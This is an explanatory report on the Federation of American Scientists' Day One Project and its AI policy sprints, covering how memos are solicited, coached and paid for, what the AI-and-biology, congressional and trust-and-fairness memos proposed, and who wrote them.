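# The Federation of American Scientists' Policy Sprints on Artificial Intelligence

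## What is a policy sprint, and why does FAS run them?

A policy sprint is a short programme in which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) invites people outside government to propose policies on one theme, coaches the authors it selects and publishes their proposals together. FAS is a think tank in Washington. According to its *Our History*, scientists and engineers from the atomic bomb project founded it in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy. It still works on nuclear weapons, and since 2018 it has also helped outside experts get policies adopted. Three of its sprints have dealt with the governance and use of AI: one on AI and biology (2023), one on bills for Congress (2024) and one on trust and fairness (2025–26). FAS also ran a sprint on AI and energy in early 2025.

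### The Day One Project

The sprints are part of the Day One Project, named for a president's first day in office. Dan Correa, a former White House adviser on innovation policy, founded the project at FAS in 2019, according to the Institute for Progress's profile *Dan Correa*. In a March 2024 essay for FAS, Correa, now its chief executive, recalled that the original pitch was to give whoever won the 2020 election 100 science and technology proposals ready to carry out. Since nobody knew who would win, FAS looked for ideas that both parties could accept.

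The public launch was in January 2020, and Luminary Labs, whose chief executive attended, described it in *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality*. FAS presented 15 starter ideas, and anyone could submit another by explaining online what the problem was, why it mattered and what to do about it. FAS would then pick a cohort from the applicants, and veteran policy experts would help its members turn their ideas into proposals over 45 days. The page for that *First Accelerator* lists 14 participants, some experienced in policy and some new to it. FAS describes this process as crowdsourcing, which can mislead, because FAS staff choose among the submissions and the public has no vote.

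The Day One Project continued after the election that prompted it. In January 2021 Joe Biden, about to take office, asked his science adviser a set of questions about the future of American science, and the project took them as an invitation and sent in proposals, as FAS reported in *Science in the Public Interest*. Between March and summer 2021 it worked with more than 30 authors on 18 technology policy ideas. By then it had eight philanthropic partners, including the Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures, according to a copy of *About the Day One Project*. Further cohorts followed, often with a partner organisation and a theme such as science education. In 2024 FAS returned to the project's original purpose with *Day One 2025*, a call for proposals to present to the winner of that November's election.

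### What a memo is

Nearly every participant writes a policy memo. This short document states a problem, names the government body that can act on it and sets out the steps that body should take.

Researchers write papers for other researchers and may reasonably end with a finding and a call for more study, but a policy memo is for an official. A USC Libraries guide for students describes the reader of a memo as someone who knows little about the subject and has little time to look into it. It advises leaving out the thesis statement and theoretical framework and concentrating on recommendations and the actions that support them. FAS's *Turning big ideas into real-world impact* similarly says that a memo should give officials what they need to act, and that drawing attention to a problem is not enough. FAS also asks applicants who the "customer" for their idea is, meaning the person in government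 who would carry it out. In a conversation with FUSE, an interviewee from FAS compared this to a startup talking to buyers to find out whether its product has a market.

FAS's memos vary widely in length. In early 2025, FAS still told prospective authors in *Democratizing the policymaking process* that memos were two or three pages long and under 1,000 words. Most people read 1,000 words in four or five minutes, but the reading times FAS gives for thirty memos from its Day One 2025 call range from five to 29 minutes. FAS now asks only that memos be concise.

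A memo about small aircraft shows the form at work. Piston-engine planes in the United States still burn leaded fuel, and Shum (2021), in *Support Electrification at Regional Airports to Preserve American Competitiveness*, begins with the harm. These planes are the country's largest source of lead emissions, and an estimated 16 million people live close enough to a regional airport to risk raised levels of lead in their blood. An academic author could have stopped there. Lauren Shum, an engineer, goes on to a numbered plan with addressees, dates and sums of money:

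- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should issue a final "endangerment finding" on leaded aviation fuel, a formal determination that its emissions endanger public health.
- The president should order the EPA and the Federal Aviation Administration to phase the fuel out over ten years, with ten years more for Alaska, where over 80% of communities depend on small planes.
- A tax of $10 per flight hour on small aircraft should help to pay for electric replacements. Shum expects it to raise more than $260 million a year.

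The EPA issued the finding in October 2023. It requires the agency to propose rules but does not itself ban anything, according to the EPA's *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft*. Erica Goldman, FAS's director of science policy entrepreneurship, writes in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* (2024) that Shum had taken her memo to EPA officials. The agency already knew of the problem, though. To support her demand for a finding, Shum cites a letter on the subject that the EPA's head wrote in 2015.

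### Four routes through FAS

An author can reach FAS by four routes, which differ in how long they take and in what FAS hopes to get from them.

| Route | Length | Purpose | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Open all year; a few hours a week for one to three months | To catch good ideas whenever they turn up | A single memo |
| Accelerator | About nine weeks | To teach a cohort how policy gets made while its members draft | Memos, and authors with some training |
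| Policy sprint | About six weeks to three months | To gather proposals on one theme by a deadline | A batch of memos |
| Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship | Five to six months, part-time | To move an idea towards adoption | Meetings, alliances and a plan for reaching officials; lately a memo as well |

The accelerator is the oldest of these and the most like a course. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2022) describes a nine-week version on technology policy in which participants drafted with the help of advisers, met experienced policymakers and got to know one another. FAS ran another, the *Early Career Researcher Science Policy Accelerator*, with the National Science Policy Network, and the application form shows that the organisers wanted newcomers. An accelerator on how societies make progress was shorter, taking FAS and 18 contributors seven weeks.

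The first programme called a "sprint" in FAS's archive of technology programmes dates from October 2022. FAS timed it for when officials were deciding how to carry out President Biden's new executive order on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biotechnology and the life sciences, and related provisions in two recent laws. In its *Bioeconomy Policy Development Sprint* (2022), FAS asked for ideas immediately, reviewed them as they arrived and expected several hours of work a week from each author it chose. It aimed to get finished memos to officials by early December, about six weeks after the call. FAS also reserved the right to fold an author's plan into one longer memo for several agencies if that suited officials better than a separate document.

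A sprint therefore has less room for teaching. FAS sought people who already had policy experience for its *Colorado Future Systems Policy Sprint*, a three-month programme in 2026 that aimed its memos at state legislators and the next governor. However, FAS uses the terms loosely. An advertisement for the fellowship describes the AI Legislative Sprint as "a Day One Project accelerator". None of the twelve programmes that FAS lists between March 2024 and June 2026 has "accelerator" in its title, and sprints seem to have taken over much of the work of the older accelerator format.

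The *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* began as a way to promote existing policy proposals. For the January to June 2025 cohort, it favoured people who had already written for the Day One Project or taken part in one of its programmes, and asked them to spend about five hours a week getting an existing proposal noticed. Members of the 2026–27 cohort, which runs from the end of September to the end of February, both write a new memo on the safety of the most advanced AI systems and work out how to reach the people who could act on it. FAS reports that 3,700 people applied to be its 2026 AI safety fellows.

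### Why FAS thinks outsiders need the help

All four routes are based on the view that many experts have usable policy ideas but do not know which official could act on them, or what that official would need in writing. In *To speed scientific progress, understand how science policy works*, Clancy, Correa and colleagues make a related complaint that research on how science works rarely changes how anyone funds or organises science. They call for closer partnerships between researchers and policymakers.

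Goldman's essay makes the argument most fully. She writes that people who get policies changed mostly learned how on the job, through informal contacts or a chance meeting with someone who taught them. She quotes Thomas Kalil, who spent more than 16 years in senior White House posts and compares the skill to riding a bicycle, which is hard to explain but possible to learn. FAS wants to teach it deliberately, to far more people.

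Goldman calls such a person a policy entrepreneur, meaning someone who develops a policy idea and keeps pressing officials to adopt it. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s. He used it for people inside or outside government who were willing to spend their own time, energy, reputation and sometimes money on a proposal in the hope of a later return. Kingdon also noticed that officials become open to new proposals for a while after an election, during the annual budget or in a national crisis. These periods are now known as policy windows. Someone who starts work on a solution only when the window opens will often be too late.

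Her main example is Julian Elliott, an Australian doctor who treated HIV patients in Cambodia in the mid-2000s and found it hard to get reliable, up-to-date evidence on what worked. Reviews of medical research took years to turn into guidelines. Elliott developed "living evidence", a method for updating guidelines continually as new studies appeared. He and his colleagues described it in a 2014 paper, and he then helped apply it to stroke and diabetes care in Australia. When COVID-19 led to thousands of new papers, an Australian taskforce used the method to review the research every week and issue agreed advice to doctors. The World Health Organization later moved towards the same approach.

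This explains why a sprint has a theme and a deadline. An election is a policy window with a known date, and FAS built the first Day One collection around an election. A new law or executive order opens a smaller window, and a sprint can get a set of proposals ready before it closes. Correa also makes the democratic argument that people with technical knowledge, or with direct experience of a problem, often have good ideas that policy circles overlook.

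Elliott is an awkward model for a programme that lasts a few weeks. He had been working for well over a decade when his policy window opened, and by then he had working guidelines to show, not just a memo. Goldman accepts that policy entrepreneurs need decades of cultivation and can never be sure when their work will have an effect. When FAS published the results of a 2025 sprint on reforming science, it called publication "just the beginning" and promised to introduce the authors to people in government. The case for sprints depends heavily on this later work, because a sprint by itself supplies little of the persistence that Goldman and Kingdon describe.

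Two readers of Goldman's essay replied in *Issues in Science and Technology*, under the title *“Ghosts” Making the World a Better Place*, and both supported her. The director of the Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub, which is a partner of FAS and so not neutral, pointed out that conventional training in policy analysis presupposes a client. A Silicon Valley engineer who wants to change AI policy has no client, and will probably not take a master's degree or move to Washington to find one. A professor of public policy at Monash University addressed the concern that experts might lose time from their real work. He answered that teamwork, networking and clear argument would make them better at that work too. That may well be true, and it gives scientists a reason to take the training, but officials could still ignore every memo they produce.

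### How large the programme is

The last precise count dates from March 2024, when Correa wrote that FAS had run 18 accelerators since its first batch of memos. Their 183 participants had produced 132 additional memos and recommendations, an average of roughly ten people and seven memos per programme. Correa was probably counting the early sprints as accelerators, since FAS often uses the two words interchangeably.

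Other totals are hard to reconcile with Correa's. Goldman, writing a few months earlier, put the number of published memos at more than 300. Some of the gap must be the first batch, which Correa left out, and memos from the open call may explain more of it, but neither of them gives a breakdown. Around January 2025, the project's website listed "200+ ideas" and "300+ contributors", so it counted fewer ideas than Goldman counted memos. By the middle of that year, *Democratizing the policymaking process* used the phrase "200+ ideas" for Day One 2025 alone. Neither Correa's letter for FAS's 2025 annual report nor the project's current page gives a new total. FAS has probably published several hundred memos since 2019. Its sprint on AI trust and fairness added ten more in June 2026.

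## How does an idea become a published memo?

In spring 2024, four people at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, thought AI companies and whistleblowers should have somewhere to report accidents and near misses. They took the idea through FAS's AI Legislation Policy Sprint, and about three months later it was published as a proposal for Congress. Robusto (2024) announced the proposal in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint*. Every idea in the sprint had to pass through the same stages.

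### From submission to publication

In *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, FAS asked applicants to fill in a form about themselves and summarise their idea by 29 March. It planned to give them a decision by about 10 April and start work in the middle of the month. It wanted bipartisan, pragmatic proposals that addressed both the risks and the potential benefits of AI. Each party narrowly controlled one chamber of Congress, which had passed none of the many AI frameworks and bills before it, so an idea that only one party liked had little chance of passing.

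FAS invited a wide range of people to apply, including AI researchers, lawyers, schoolteachers, union organisers and journalists. It preferred people with policy experience but would accept those interested in gaining some.

Successful applicants attended up to three or four group sessions and spent three to four hours a week on the sprint, much of it drafting in their own time. Each had one-on-one help from a mentor on FAS's staff and access to a technical editor. FAS also arranged for them to meet veteran policymakers, who could explain how a policy gets carried out. The finished proposal was to be 1,000–3,000 words long and, unlike FAS's earlier memos to federal agencies, had to be one that Congress could turn into law. Legislation can provide new powers or money, rather than relying on powers that agencies already have, but it needs a majority to pass.

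Robusto's announcement is dated 25 June. Dutta (2024), in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, announced another memo on 28 June, so the work took about ten weeks from the start in mid-April. The final batch had 15 memos, according to FAS's *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024). FAS hoped to invite the authors to pitch their proposals online to policymakers and congressional staff afterwards. It promised to work with its "legislative partners" to advance the proposals, but told applicants that it could not guarantee that anyone would take up a particular recommendation.

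### How the three AI sprints differ

FAS changed the rules for each sprint. The table compares the 2024 rules with those in FAS's *Bio x AI Policy Development Sprint* (2023) and FAS's *Policy Sprint* (2025), the call for the trust and fairness sprint. It omits the AI and energy sprint because FAS's *AI & Energy Policy Sprint 2025* (2025) lists the seven memos but not the rules or pay.

| | AI and biology (2023) | Bills for Congress (2024) | Trust and fairness (2025–26) |
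|---|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress; also the White House, Congress and agencies | Congress | A specific audience in federal, state, local, tribal or territorial government |
| What applicants submit | Up to 350 words, including a plan of action | A form with personal details and a summary of the idea | Answers to eight questions about the idea, up to 300 words on policy experience, and a résumé or LinkedIn page |
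| Selection criteria | Specific, possible at federal level, open to bipartisan action | Bipartisan, pragmatic, addresses risks and benefits | A documented fairness harm, a particular sector or community, sound evidence, a solution that is feasible soon |
| Duration | About two months | About ten weeks | Nearly seven months from the deadline to publication |
| Hours | 15–20 in total | 3–4 a week | Not stated |
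| Pay | None mentioned | $1,500 per accepted proposal | $2,000 per memo, after publication |
| Length of product | 1–1.5 pages | 1,000–3,000 words | No limit stated; the memos take 10–20 minutes to read |
| Outside review | Discussion with other experts in the group | Policy advisers and veteran policymakers; no formal review mentioned | Review by a group of 17 outside experts |

The 2023 sprint had the lightest process and the most collaboration. Participants met three to five times to discuss the field and refine one another's ideas, then each wrote about a page. FAS planned to assemble these pages into a "menu" of recommendations. It also said it would not publish details of tools or vulnerabilities that could help someone misuse biology.

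By 2025 FAS expected more from applicants. The form for its 2022 accelerator for early-career researchers had asked for a summary of their idea in 50 words or less. Applicants to the trust and fairness sprint had to describe their experience of writing memos, analysing who has a stake in a policy and using "policy levers", FAS's term for the mechanisms through which government can act. Those who had never used a lever could instead explain what one was and give examples.

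The 2025 call also required applicants to disclose any use of general-purpose AI models in drafting the proposal and to show that they had used them carefully. Neither earlier call mentions this. The rule appears in the same item as the requirement to cite sources correctly, so FAS may have been worried about invented references, which language models sometimes produce.

It is hard to tell how selective the sprints are, because FAS announced the 15 memos of 2024 and the ten of 2026 without saying how many people had applied. For its 2026 sprint on Colorado, FAS said it and its partners chose nine ideas from "dozens of applications", which is too vague to calculate an acceptance rate. FAS gave a firmer number of applicants only for the 2026 Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, in the title of *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

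### What the work pays

In 2024, a sole author who worked three to four hours a week for ten weeks would have spent 30–40 hours on a memo, so the $1,500 stipend came to roughly $38–50 an hour. But FAS paid per proposal, and ARI's memo had four authors, who would have received $375 each from an equal split. The smaller payment may not matter much to advocacy group staff, who can write a memo as part of their job, but it matters more to the teachers and union organisers FAS hoped to attract, who would probably be writing in their evenings.

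For the trust and fairness sprint, FAS paid $2,000 per memo to one author, who could share it with co-authors. Since FAS paid only after publication, authors had to wait months for the money. The Colorado sprint paid less for more work, offering $1,500 for three to five hours a week over three months, or around $23–38 an hour.

### What coaching changes in a draft

The coaching is meant to turn an opinion about what should happen into instructions for a particular official. It begins with the application form, where FAS in 2025 asked applicants which government body they were addressing, why it was the right one, and which existing laws or programmes were relevant. Authors then develop their answers with FAS staff, at least through written exchanges. In a simple example, ARI's memo proposes that Congress set up a voluntary reporting system by law and that a federal agency, probably the National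 Institute of Standards and Technology, run it.

A fuller example is *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, which FAS published in October 2026. It did not come from one of the three AI sprints, but FAS publishes memos only by people who have taken part in one of its programmes. The memo concerns an executive order that sets up classified tests of the cyber capabilities of new AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to write the tests, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. A critic might simply say that someone independent should check the results. The memo goes further:

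- The Department of Defense should give the job to research centres that it already sponsors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.
- It can do so through its existing agreements with the centres, under a procurement rule that the memo cites by number.
- The work would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. If the department cannot find the full amount, it could begin with a one-year pilot.
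- The process would have five steps. Agencies write the tests, the department assigns a centre, the centre tests the model on secure computers and sends in a classified report, and the NSA's director makes the final decision.

An official could disagree with every line of this and would still know exactly what to disagree with.

It is unclear how much of that precision comes from the coaching, since FAS publishes the finished memos but not the first drafts. Participants mostly describe what happened to them rather than to their drafts. Grace Wickerson was a doctoral student in materials science when they joined an FAS accelerator and wrote a memo on bias in medical innovation. Wickerson told FAS that academics often don't realise that a great idea makes no difference unless the right people see it. Wickerson also credited FAS with giving them a platform and the confidence to approach officials.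 This assessment is hardly independent, since Wickerson later became a fellow at FAS and then joined its staff.

FAS's website also carries four enthusiastic, anonymous testimonials. One writer went "from 0 to 100 in 9 weeks". A public policy student valued having to test ideas on other participants and experienced policymakers, and someone who teaches telecommunications policy learned about writing concisely and persuasively. FAS chose the testimonials, and all four were already on its site around January 2025. Two describe the nine-week accelerator, and none mentions an AI sprint. Robusto and Dutta did not describe the coaching when they announced their proposals from the 2024 sprint. The best evidence that coaching improves drafts is therefore the form of the finished memos, but some authors, including ARI's, might have written that way without help.

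### What so short a process can check

In 30–40 hours an author can find out whether an agency has the power to do what the memo asks, whether someone else has already proposed it, and whether the sources support the claims. There is no time to collect new evidence or try the policy out. Cost estimates are likely to be rough. The memo on the NSA's tests says that a firm figure would need a formal estimate from the Department of Defense and the research centres, and its highest estimate of the first-year cost is two and a half times its lowest.

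Predicting how an institution will behave once it has a new duty is harder still. FAS's *SOURCE CODE*, the paper that introduces the trust and fairness memos, gives two examples. California passed a law requiring the state to list the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies used. The state at first wrongly reported that there were none, because it had relied largely on an email survey in which agencies reported on themselves. New York's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but many employers had never collected the demographic data an audit needs. A memo proposing either law could have named the right body, cited a sound legal basis and listed sensible steps without anticipating these problems.

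FAS cites such failures as a main reason for the sprint, and says that each memo accounts for the resources and capacity of the institution that would have to act. It is sensible to ask this of authors, but one who has never worked in the agency may struggle to judge what it can do. *SOURCE CODE* calls testing the ideas in practice "the next step".

Outside reviewers can fill some gaps in an author's knowledge. Langevin, Siegel Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Americans Would Trust AI More if Policies Ensuring Fairness Were Implemented* that the trust and fairness sprint had 17 advisers from universities, civil rights organisations, think tanks and elsewhere. The advisers helped choose the project's focus and reviewed each memo. They took part as individuals, and taking part did not mean they endorsed the recommendations. Langevin and colleagues describe the review as a way to strengthen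 the memos and do not mention any power to reject one. It therefore offers less assurance than peer review at a journal, where reviewers can recommend against publication.

The Colorado sprint came closer to testing ideas on the people who would use them. FAS and its partners brought together 20 people from the state's workforce and education systems to discuss the barriers they faced, and gave the results to the authors. They also arranged formal reviews by local and national experts. FAS reports that authors had already discussed their ideas with legislators, agency leaders and the staff of candidates for governor. Meeting a memo's intended readers can reveal objections that editors might miss, but the 2024 rules left such meetings until after publication.

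### After publication

In June 2026 FAS marked the release of the trust and fairness memos with a briefing in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. FAS's invitation, *Source Code*, describes two hours of panel discussions followed by a reception at a nearby wine bar for policymakers, researchers and Washington's AI policy community. The event page lists 99 attendees but not how many worked for Congress. Briefings like this give authors a chance to meet congressional staff, though two hours leaves little time for each of the ten memos.

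The Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship offers longer support. For the 2025 AI safety cohort, FAS gave preference to past participants, including those from the 2024 AI sprint, and to people who were early in their careers or had little policy experience. Fellows received $5,000, an FAS email address, a monthly meeting with a mentor and training from the Aspen Institute. They had to produce at least three pieces of work to advance their idea, report their progress halfway through, and finish with a portfolio recording whom they had met, what had gone wrong and what openings remained for future action.

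*Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) reports that the cohort had six fellows and that FAS published six memos from it. The memos' subjects ranged from the use of AI in nuclear command systems to grants that would help state and local governments deal with AI. Although the programme was designed to get ideas adopted, its published results were mostly more memos. Much of a fellow's work takes place in private meetings, so the memos alone are a poor measure of what the fellows did.

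FAS also pays the current fellows $5,000 for about 100 hours' work, and may give another $1,000 to whoever produces the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan. It planned a retreat in California in early November. The fellows are due to present their memos to policymakers in Washington in the week of 22 February 2027, days before the fellowship ends.

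## What did the AI sprints propose, and who wrote the proposals?

The three AI sprints produced 31 proposals: six on AI and biology, 15 for Congress and ten on trust and fairness. In the first two batches, most authors wanted the government to create something, such as an office, a research centre, a grant programme or a set of standards, and few wanted it to ban a use of AI.

### AI and biology

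FAS published *Bio x AI*, the 2023 batch, six weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI. Five of its six recommendations build on specific sections of that order. FAS also hoped the batch would inform the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. FAS's press release, *The Biorevolution is Underway* (2023), gives the total as five recommendations rather than six.

Most of the batch concerns biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that can help to design proteins or viruses. Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose explain why these tools are hard to regulate. A model that predicts which viral mutations would make a vaccine work better can very likely also find mutations that help a virus to escape the vaccine. Three of the recommendations deal with oversight of the tools, and they put different people in charge:

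- Moulange and Rose want the government to test the tools. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would run a joint programme costing $2 million a year, plus $10 million a year for a secure place to run the tests.
- Oliver Crook wants scientists to oversee one another. Developers would fill in a checklist at each stage of their work, and a committee at their own institution would review it and publish its proceedings. He asks for $5 million for the National Institutes of Health to manage the scheme.
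- Samuel Curtis wants the government to pay for a computing cloud where researchers around the world could use the tools while staff watched for misuse. He worries that tighter restrictions would slow down medical research and damage developers' careers.

Two more recommendations concern the step where a digital design becomes a physical organism. Tessa Alexanian wants guidance for automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely, so that the laboratories check who the customer is and what the experiment is for. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders against databases of known sequences, but a sequence designed with AI may not resemble any of them. Shrestha Rath therefore wants developers of design tools to work with developers of screening tools.

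Jennifer Clarke proposes an office for AI in the Department of Agriculture, costing $5 million a year for five years. One of her concerns is that farmers will come to depend on a few AI platforms, so one cyberattack could do great damage.

### Bills for Congress

FAS sorts the 15 memos of 2024 into four themes.

| Theme | Memos | What the authors want from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | 4 | A foundation to raise private money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); a visa for founders of AI companies; shared workspaces for classified defence work; legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems |
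| Trust, safety and privacy | 3 | An AI incident reporting system; an early warning system for threats that use AI; stronger privacy for children's voices online |
| Education | 6 | Two teacher training programmes; a national research centre; grants to states; faster studies of classroom AI; protection for students with disabilities from the effects of monitoring software |
| Health care | 2 | Standards for sharing data; measures to reduce health disparities |

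Although FAS wanted bipartisan proposals, some appeal to one party's concerns more than the other's. In *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa*, Burke (2024) writes about beating China. His visa would go to founders who had raised money from American investors and who would live in an economically distressed area and hire at least five Americans in the first year. In *Addressing the Disproportionate Impacts of Student Online Activity Monitoring Software*, Fuller and Kubatzky (2024) write about civil rights. They want Congress to double the budget of the Education Department's civil rights office to $280 million, partly to handle complaints about software that monitors students' online activity.

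The education memos overlap considerably. Bickerstaff, DePriest and Crouch (2024), in *Establish a Teacher AI Literacy Development Program*, and Drozda (2024), in *A National Training Program for AI-Ready Students*, each ask Congress to create a teacher training programme at the National Science Foundation. Three other memos propose new centres. Ernest's *A National Center for AI in Education* (2024) proposes a $10 million research centre at a university. FAS's *Supporting States in Balanced Approaches to AI in K-12 Education* proposes $500 million for state grants and a centre to help states use them. Fuller and Kubatzky want a national centre for technical help. FAS does not advise which training programme or centre to prefer.

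The memos also differ in how ready they are to use. FAS's *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* consists largely of a draft bill. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, supply legal text for one of their two recommendations. That text would extend a Defense Department scheme, which rewards people for finding security flaws in AI models, to cover unsafe behaviour as well. Drozda, by contrast, gives figures that are hard to reconcile, with 50,000 educators by the third year in his text but a total of only 12,000 after five years in his table.

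FAS's *GenAI in Education Research Accelerator* (2024) proposes quicker ways to find out whether AI teaching tools work. Its authors disclose that they used an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, to help clarify and synthesise their ideas.

### One memo in detail: the incident reporting hub

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) begin by asking what an AI company would do if it found that its model had a dangerous new capability. It might tell the public, tell the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem. The four authors, all from ARI, argue that the federal government has no adequate way to learn about such cases. The Responsible AI Collaborative and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both keep databases of AI incidents. These databases rely mainly on media reports, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents, and each lasts only as long as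 its host supports it.

Under the proposal, Congress would create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could report events that have caused harm and hazards likely to cause it. They would explain whether the problem arose by itself or through deliberate misuse. The form would allow plenty of detail but require little, because companies might not bother with a long form or might fear leaking secrets.

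Different people would see different parts of a report:

- The hub's staff would know who had sent it, but the reporter could stay anonymous to everyone else.
- Only government agencies could see sensitive details of an AI system.
- Organisations that sent in reports might get earlier or fuller access to the data, if they let the hub share a redacted version of their own.
- The public would often get a less detailed version.

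Croxton and colleagues chose NIST as host by following the aviation model. NASA runs the Federal Aviation Administration's confidential reporting system as a neutral third party, so people in aviation can report a problem without going straight to their regulator. NIST would have the same role, since it writes standards with companies and does not enforce rules against them. It also has relevant experience, because its experts already analyse a public list of software vulnerabilities. Croxton and colleagues considered the government's cybersecurity agency as host but doubt it has the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological weapons. They also name the Food and Drug Administration as a model but do not explain what they would copy from it.

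The proposal is weakest on why a company would report. Its argument is that companies will do so because reporting builds public trust, wins favour with enforcement agencies and makes everyone safer. Those reasons may be enough for a minor fault, but a company that has found a dangerous capability nobody else knows about has much stronger reasons to keep quiet. The proposal opens with this case, and its better answer is legal protection for employees who report against their employer's wishes.

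The hub would also be less separate from regulators than the aviation comparison suggests. Its staff might pass incidents to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want to minimise retribution against organisations that come forward but do not specify how, which is probably the first thing a company's lawyers would ask.

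The proposal's scope and cost are unsettled too. Its examples of AI harm range from image searches that show too few women as chief executives to assistance with weapons of mass destruction. Staff would follow up "credible" threats, but the proposal gives no test of credibility. It estimates the cost at $10–25 million a year and leaves open where the money would come from. For the upper figure it cites a programme for reporting cyber incidents that received $73.9 million, about three times as much. It notes that companies must report to that programme and that the programme has to write regulations, but it does not show how $25 million was derived from $73.9 million.

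Another memo in the batch, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, would give a similar job to a different agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would collect and distribute reports on AI capabilities with both civilian and military uses. The memo also proposes legal requirements for developers of advanced AI. Congress could adopt both plans, but companies would then need to know what to report to each office.

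### Trust and fairness

The ten memos of 2026 are mostly about AI that governments, schools and employers already use on people. FAS's framing essay, *SOURCE CODE: A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026), describes a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud that was wrong in 85% of the cases it flagged. It also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. FAS argues that trust depends on procedures, such as rules for buying AI and ways to correct its mistakes, and that statements of principle will not win over these worried adults.

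Half of the memos deal at least partly with how government buys and uses AI, according to Langevin and colleagues. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari write about how states should buy AI. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch want state leaders to decide whether a system is appropriate before working out how to introduce it. J.B. Branch writes about AI in schools, and Jon Peha about software that drafts police reports. Anna Lenhart proposes a federal pilot in which people affected by an AI system's decisions would have representatives, an idea she takes from public engagement in drug development.

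The other five cover a wider range of topics. Y. Tony Yang writes about AI in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Wilneida Negrón writes about algorithms that set workers' pay and shifts. Liza Paudel wants data centre developers to sign enforceable agreements with local communities, with numerical targets and independent monitoring. Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman would use money from legal settlements with large technology companies to protect the public from further harm. Ziwei Qi, Tatiana Lin and Ayokunle Olagoke want officials in Kansas and elsewhere to check how AI policies affect rural areas.

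At least four of the ten are addressed wholly or partly to states, whereas the 2024 memos were all for Congress. FAS does not directly explain the change. Langevin and colleagues come closest when they write that the ideas are "grounded in existing authority" and that policymakers already have many of the tools they need. FAS makes the same point about Branch's memo, which relies on powers that states and the federal Department of Education already hold over purchasing and oversight. Another clue is an earlier article by Langevin, one of the sprint's leaders. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin 2024) contrasted the voluntary federal approach with the binding rules and penalties that lawmakers in Colorado and New York City were already passing, and concluded that states and cities were ready to act on some issues before the federal government.

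### Who the authors were

FAS describes its work as "democratizing the policymaking process". If so, many authors should be people who do not already work on policy for a living. The table counts authors by employer, where the employer is documented. For 2024, it covers ten of the 15 memos.

| Type of employer | AI and biology (2023) | Bills for Congress (2024) | Trust and fairness (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
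| University | 1 | 0 | Not established |
| Think tank | 3 | 4 | Not established |
| Advocacy group | 0 | 6 | Not established |
| Education organisation | 0 | 3 | Not established |
| Employer not established | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| **Authors counted** | **7** | **20** | **15** |

Of the 17 authors with a documented employer, 13 worked for think tanks or advocacy groups. In 2023 they included Moulange and Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Curtis of The Future Society. In 2024 they included the four from ARI, three from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and two from the National Center for Learning Disabilities. None of the 17 worked for a school or for a company that develops AI models. The three authors in the education row wrote the teacher training memo that AI for Education's *Teacher AI Literacy Development Program* calls "our proposal".

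This count probably overstates the share of policy professionals, because organisations tend to announce their staff's publications, which makes those authors easier to identify. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, for instance, are counted as unknown, although they based their memo on their own academic paper. But even if none of the ten unknown authors from 2023 and 2024 worked for a think tank or advocacy group, such staff would still make up 13 of 27, or nearly half.

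One of the 13 worked for FAS, which ran the competition. Langevin writes that her colleague Alex Srdanovic wrote the memo on a foundation for NIST. Robusto reports that the incident memo came from ARI's policy and government affairs teams. In April 2024, as the sprint was starting, ARI and FAS were among the organisations behind a letter urging Congress to fund NIST's work on AI, which more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed, according to FAS (2024). There is no sign that this connection helped ARI's application, but ARI clearly had ways to reach Congress besides the sprint.

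FAS never promised to exclude such people, and its 2024 call invited policy analysts alongside scientists, teachers and union organisers. An author's employer is also only a rough guide to whose views a memo represents. Fuller and Kubatzky work for an advocacy group, but they drew on its survey of 1,349 young adults, which asked those with learning disabilities how the disability affected their mental health. Few of those respondents would have had the time or the contacts to write to Congress themselves.

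Still, "democratizing" is too strong a word for the results so far. The sprints give people outside government a way to make detailed proposals, but many of those people already do this for a living.

### Who sets the agenda

Authors choose what to propose, but FAS chooses the theme, the audience and the winners. Donors may also have some influence. The Kapor Foundation supported the trust and fairness sprint, and FAS issued the call for proposals "in collaboration with" the foundation as part of a two-year initiative. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this support but don't give the amount or say whether the foundation helped choose the theme or the memos.

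Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was a partner of the Day One Project in 2021. The AI sprints all came later, so the partnership does not show that Schmidt Futures funded any of them.

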